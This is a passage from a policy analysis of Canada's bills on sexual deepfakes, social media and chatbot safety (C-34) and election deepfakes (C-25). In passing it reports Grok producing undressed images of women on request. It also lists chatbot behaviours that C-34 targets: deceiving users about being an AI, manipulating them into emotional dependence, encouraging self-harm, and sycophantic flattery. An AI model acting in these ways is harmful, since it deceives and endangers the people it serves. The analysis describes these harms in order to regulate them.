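Lawton said the 48-hour rule would place responsibility on technology companies. The enacted rule, in section 164.1, binds the "custodian of the computer system" that holds the image. That could be a social network, but the 48 hours begin only when a court orders deletion, not when a victim complains. Before that, a judge must have reason to believe that the image is on a system within the court's jurisdiction, and the court must be satisfied that someone committed an offence with it, by which time the image can have spread widely. A justice department official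 told the committee it was unclear whether the deadline would speed up removal or slow it down. C-34 would instead put removal duties directly on platforms.

The maximum sentence rises to 14 years only if the accused knew, or ought to have known, that the image was made during or just after an aggravated sexual assault on the person depicted. A deepfake of an assault that never happened does not meet this condition, so the increase will rarely affect deepfakes.

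Kim welcomed the committee's attention to the harm deepfakes do, but doubted there would be enough resources to meet the removal deadline. Solomon said on 11 May that C-16 was part of a wider effort and indicated that the coming privacy and online harms bills could also address the problem. He tabled C-36 five weeks later. In his answer, he conceded that the criminal law is not enough by itself, so the protection he promised in January depends partly on bills that have yet to pass.

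### The "likely to be mistaken" test

Kim also asked who decides whether an image is likely to be mistaken for a real recording, the survivor or the police. A judge or jury would decide at trial. But police and prosecutors first decide whether to bring a case, so a victim's case may never reach trial if the fake looks slightly wrong.

Marck describes a more basic objection from the National Association of Women and the Law, which argues that the harm comes from using a woman's likeness to make sexual material, whether or not anyone believes the result is real. A convincing image of a woman having sex in outer space could humiliate her, even though no viewer would take it for a recording. The association wanted the law to require only that the image show the person's body in a "reasonably convincing manner," the test Manitoba uses in its civil law.

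This matters for the Grok images because users on X often asked for the edit in public, directly below the original photograph, so everyone in the thread could see that the result was fake. A realistic edit should still qualify if a court looks at the picture alone. But if the court considers what viewers knew, the act might not cover this most public form of the abuse, or images labelled "AI-generated." The act refers to the depiction, which favours looking at the picture alone, but no court appears to have ruled on the point.

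The government accepts that the offence limits freedom of expression, and it relies on the strict test to show that the limit is narrow. Even so, a privacy lawyer warned in *Canada's new proposed law to outlaw explicit deepfakes* (2026) that the offence could catch political satire and that the existing public-good defence might not protect it. A looser test would help more victims but would be harder to defend in court. Manitoba's wording seems the better compromise because it would still exclude crude cartoons of politicians.

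### Charges since the law changed

Police do not appear to have laid any charges under the new definition yet. This is unsurprising, since it applies only to acts committed after 18 July 2026 and investigations take time. In August the Royal Newfoundland Constabulary announced charges against a 17-year-old over altered images of teenage girls (*RNC Charge Youth with Sex Offences*, 2026), but the investigation began with reports police received in January. According to Strickland's *RNC Stressing Seriousness of Using AI to Alter and Share Photos* (2026), the charges were for child sexual abuse material.

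Without the new definition, police used existing offences in cases with adult victims. In May, the Ottawa Police Service's *Multi-jurisdictional investigation into alleged online exploitation and harassment; two men charged* (2026) described an investigation that involved deepfakes of women. One man faced 25 counts each of harassment, uttering threats and obscenity, while the other faced two counts of publishing an intimate image, among other charges. In June, Winnipeg police charged a 17-year-old with harassing a teacher and distributing intimate images of her, some of them made with AI (Macintosh, 2026, *Winnipeg teen charged for bombarding city teacher with disturbing images*). They arrested him two days after royal assent, four weeks before the new definition's effective date. If the images are all fakes, the intimate-image charge could fail for the same reason as the one in Nova Scotia.

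For images of adults, C-16 covers only sharing sexual deepfakes and threatening to share them, although some MPs told the House of Commons that it would criminalise creating them. In Alberta, a peace officer admitted using an AI app to make intimate images of female co-workers from their social media photographs, but said he had not shared them. The province's police watchdog found no crime, CTV News reports, partly because the old definition still applied and partly because there was no evidence that he had distributed anything. The lack of such evidence would still clear him today.

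Other countries go further. England and Wales have made it an offence to create such an image without consent or to ask someone else to create it (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*). South Korea punishes creation with up to seven years in prison and also punishes possession and viewing. A ban on creation is harder to enforce and intrudes further into private life, since police would rarely learn of an image that never left a phone. But it would let police act before an image spreads, and it would have given the officer's co-workers a criminal remedy. For now, his employer is handling the matter under its code of conduct.

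## The bills on social media, chatbots and election deepfakes

C-16 punishes people who share sexual deepfakes but does little about the companies whose services make or spread them. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, targets those companies. When Marc Miller, the Minister of Canadian Identity and Culture, introduced it on 10 June 2026, the Government of Canada (2026) argued that existing laws respond after harm has happened but require very little of online services to prevent it. C-25, the last of the four bills Solomon cites, concerns elections. Another minister, Steven MacKinnon, sponsored it.

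### Which services C-34 covers

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would regulate AI chatbots and social media services, including live-streaming and pornography sites where users share content. It would cover services with a large number of users, and cabinet would set that number. Cabinet could also add a smaller service that posed a significant risk.

A chatbot counts if the public can reach it online, it converses in ordinary language, its answers are not fully scripted, and someone could use it to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as one with a friend or therapist. The last condition depends on what the chatbot can do, regardless of its advertised purpose. A general assistant such as ChatGPT therefore probably qualifies, but a shop's chatbot that can only track parcels does not.

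The definition also seems to miss "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph into a fake nude without any conversation. Cabinet could add them as another type of online service if the Commission found that they posed a significant risk to children. Even then, their makers would have to follow only the rules on protecting children and reporting to the Commission.

The duties on social media services would not apply to private messages. If a boy shared a fake nude of a classmate in a group chat, C-34 would not require the platform to remove it. Miller gave private messaging as one reason for leaving out gaming platforms, but he is now thinking of adding them, according to *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms* (Collins, 2026).

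### What social media services would have to do

C-34 lists seven types of harmful content: intimate images shared without consent, material that sexually victimises a child, content that induces a child to self-harm, content used to bully a child, and content that foments hatred, incites violence or promotes terrorism. Social media services would have to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that users see any of it. The Government of Canada argues in *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* that these companies should answer for the risks because they design the algorithms that spread harmful content.

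The bill does not require companies to remove most of this content. For example, a platform might deal with hateful posts by no longer recommending them. C-34 also says companies need not limit users' expression unreasonably or search their whole service for harmful content.

Each company would have to give the Commission a digital safety plan that describes the risks it has found, what it is doing about them and how well its measures work. It would also have to publish the plan, minus any trade secrets. This requirement comes close to AIDA's duty to assess and reduce risk, but covers only these services and harms. It would also make it harder for a company to hide a careless assessment like the one xAI made of Grok. However, the Commission would not have to approve a plan before a service launched.

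The Commission could impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of gross global revenue, whichever is greater. C-36 has the same limit for a whole investigation, but under C-34 each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a violation lasting 30 days could in theory lead to 30 penalties. A company convicted in court of defying a Commission order could be fined up to $20 million or 5 per cent of gross global revenue, whichever is greater.

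### Intimate images and synthetic content

C-34 has a stricter rule for intimate images, including deepfakes, and for child sexual abuse material. Once a user flagged such an image, the service would have 24 hours to block it in Canada, unless the complaint was frivolous or repeated an earlier one. The person who posted the image could then object, and the service would decide whether to restore it. If the service didn't resolve the problem, the victim could complain to the Commission. If the Commission took up the complaint, it would have to order the image blocked while it considered the case.

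For most victims, C-34's blocking rule would be the most useful remedy in the four bills, because the 48-hour limit in C-16 starts only when a court orders deletion and the deletion right in C-36 has no fixed deadline. But C-34 would block the image only for people in Canada, and it uses the same "likely to be mistaken" test as C-16, so an obvious fake could stay up. Services could also temporarily block lawful pictures, because they would have to block an image after any complaint they could not dismiss as frivolous or repetitive.

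Social media services would also have to label realistic synthetic images, video and audio as far as is reasonable, but only if the content met criteria the Commission would set later. A label would help viewers who might otherwise believe a fake speech, but it would do much less for a woman depicted in a fake nude.

### Chatbots

Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk that their systems give users any of the seven types of harmful content. This would cover a chatbot that undresses women on request, as Grok did. They would also have to guard against four types of behaviour:

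- Posing as a human being or otherwise deceiving users about being an AI system.
- Posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice on that basis.
- Manipulating a user into an emotional attachment that may lead them to withdraw from other people or lose touch with reality.
- Encouraging self-harm, suicide or serious violence.

If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation immediately and direct them to a crisis service where a human is available. This could save a teenager who would otherwise have kept talking to the chatbot. It might also discourage some users from mentioning such thoughts. The ban on accounts for under-16s does not cover chatbots, so a 12-year-old could still use one, with whatever safety features the Commission required.

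Solomon did not sponsor these rules, but in June he counted C-34 among his four bills, and on 23 September he cited its chatbot rules when reporters asked whether Canada was leading international work on AI safety. Until now he has had to rely on persuasion. For example, he told a senator that he had raised questions about safety with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. C-34 would give the government legal means to press such companies.

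Miller has linked the bill to the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) quotes him telling MPs that online hate leads some people to take it out on others, as happened there. C-34 would require the Commission to write guidelines on when a company should tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) that a user may kill or seriously injure someone. Companies would not have to follow the guidelines, but they would have to tell the Commission how they decide whether to notify police and how often they do so. A ministerial review, due to start within three years, would recommend whether to make notification mandatory. A mandatory rule would alert police to more threats, but it would also send them many private conversations with people who would never hurt anyone.

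Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, wanted it to do more about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). The bill's clause on manipulation probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that praised a ruinous business plan. But the Commission could add new types of harmful behaviour by regulation, so Parliament wouldn't have to pass another act to cover sycophancy.

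### The ban on accounts for under-16s

Cabinet would decide which social media services must use age checks to prevent anyone under 16 from having an account. Children under 16 could still see whatever a service shows to people without accounts. Companies could use the personal information collected for age checks only to check age, and would have to destroy it afterwards.

The Commission could exempt a service that had adequate safeguards for children. Liberal MP Brendan Hanley called this an "earned exemption model" rather than a blanket ban, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). This is a good incentive, because a company that wanted its young users back would have to make its service safer.

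Geist objects that the government plans to ban first and exempt later, with no defined criteria or timeline for exemptions. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, told the House that by the government's own estimates the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. Until then, even services that the Commission later exempted would have to check the ages of millions of people. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to use search and posting history to confirm that most adults are old enough, but people close to 16 would have to show photo ID or submit to a face scan. It also says a blanket ban could fail in court on freedom of expression grounds, as a similar ban did in France.

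Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised MPs to delay the ban until the Commission can assess safety plans and grant exemptions. A delay would keep the incentive and avoid many unnecessary checks, but would leave younger children on the current services for longer.

People concerned with children's welfare want more from the bill. The Canadian Bar Association's *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids’ online safety* calls for amendments to protect children's distinct rights. Dr. Charlotte Moore Hepburn of Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children told MPs that regulation should be part of a wider effort that includes education about the online world and better mental health services. Laidlaw wants the bill to require safety plans to deal with addictive design and recommender systems, because an endless feed of innocent videos can keep a child up all night without containing any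 of the seven types of harmful content. The Commission could require safer designs, but C-34 does not say what they must be.

### The rules left to cabinet and the Commission

In *Everything All At Once*, published the day Miller introduced C-34, Geist (2026) called the bill a risky "Trust Us" bet. He has since complained that it leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations and relies on a Commission that does not exist. The bill does leave many issues to regulations. Its main list of matters on which the Commission may make them has 31 items, from parental controls to the labelling of synthetic content. Cabinet would decide how many users a service needs before the act applies to it, which platforms the ban covers and which AI systems fall outside the definition of a chatbot. It could also change the 24-hour deadline for intimate images.

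One government MP replied that settling every issue in the text would produce a 1,500-page bill, which Geist finds implausible. A better argument for flexible rules is that chatbots change quickly, so a detailed list of safety features could be out of date before the act took effect. That argument applies to technical standards but not to the number of users or the choice of platforms, which Parliament could settle now.

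AIDA had a similar weakness because it left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations. C-34 is somewhat better because it specifies which harms a chatbot company must prevent, although a company cannot yet tell whether or exactly how the act will cover it.

### When C-34 could take effect

As of 5 December 2026, C-34 was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so Miller can largely decide which amendments pass. The Conservatives want a narrower definition of hate, closer to the one in criminal law. They have some reason to worry, since the threat of large penalties could lead platforms to remove lawful posts. The government can answer that C-34 carries no prison sentences and does not require platforms to remove hate speech.

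The bill must still pass the House and the Senate, so its duties cannot take effect before 2027. Cabinet would choose the starting dates and could begin the ban soon after royal assent, once it had set the user threshold and named the platforms. The government estimates that the Commission would not be ready to make rules or grant exemptions before 2028. Collins reports that the 2026 budget puts its cost at $176 million over five years.

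### Election deepfakes and Bill C-25

openparliament.ca's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) shows that MacKinnon introduced C-25 on 26 March. It received royal assent on 18 June, two days after Osman published Solomon's remarks on the four bills. Elections law already made it an offence to pose as a candidate. But someone who fakes a video of a party leader is not posing as the leader, and the old offence did not cover that, according to BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures*.

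The Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) makes it an offence to create or distribute a false image or voice recording of certain people with intent to mislead, if it is likely to be mistaken for the real person. The law protects party leaders, candidates, people seeking a nomination or a party's leadership, and election officials, among others. In 2024, a robocall that faked President Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary. The new offence would cover the same call in the voice of a Canadian party leader. It would not usually cover a fake endorsement from a retired prime minister, who is protected only when acting for a party or campaign.

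The offence is already in force and applies all year, inside and outside Canada. Changes to elections law normally do not apply to an election called within six months of royal assent, but Parliament exempted this offence from that rule.

The only express exception is for parody or satire. The accused must show that the work was "manifestly" meant that way, which could be difficult for a deadpan satirist. There is no exception for news, but a broadcaster that shows a deepfake to expose it does not intend to mislead anyone.

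This law goes further than C-16 in that it punishes people for creating a deepfake as well as for sharing it. But because it requires proof of intent, it will rarely apply to a platform that merely hosts one. During a campaign, the Commissioner of Canada Elections can ask a court for an injunction, usually with 48 hours' notice, which can be waived in urgent cases. A convincing fake released the night before a vote could still do damage before a court acts.

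### Political parties and voters' data

C-25 also deals with the personal information that parties hold about voters. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, told senators on 28 May that neither PIPEDA nor the Privacy Act applies to federal parties, according to the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs' *Evidence* (2026). Since 2018 parties have had to publish privacy policies, but these can leave out many of the protections in ordinary privacy law. In March 2026, Bill C-4 retroactively excluded federal parties from provincial privacy laws.

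C-25 requires political parties to secure voters' information and to tell people about a breach that creates a real risk of significant harm. It also bars parties from selling the information or misleading people about why they collect it. Dufresne welcomed these changes but called them a small improvement. He recommended also requiring parties to get consent, limit what they collect, and let people see and correct their information. He wanted parties to report breaches to an independent regulator within seven days, and cited a recent leak of Alberta's list of electors that exposed domestic violence survivors' addresses.

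Elizabeth Denham, who as the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner investigated how political campaigns used data, told the committee that Canadians have more legal rights against their dentist than against a party seeking their vote.

A senator reported that MacKinnon thought it unrealistic to obtain informed consent when candidates already find door-knocking difficult. Denham replied that a voter who chooses to talk to a canvasser gives implied consent, and that British parties can instead rely on a legitimate interest in democratic engagement. She was concerned about parties that scrape the web, buy data from brokers and build psychological profiles. Dufresne added that small businesses, some of them less sophisticated than parties, already follow privacy law.

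Parliament passed C-25 three weeks later without adding a consent requirement or a duty to report breaches to a regulator. C-36 would probably not impose these requirements on political parties, because it covers personal information that organisations handle in the course of commercial activity. A voter could use it to ask a bank why its software refused her a loan, but she would have no similar right to ask a party how its software had profiled her.
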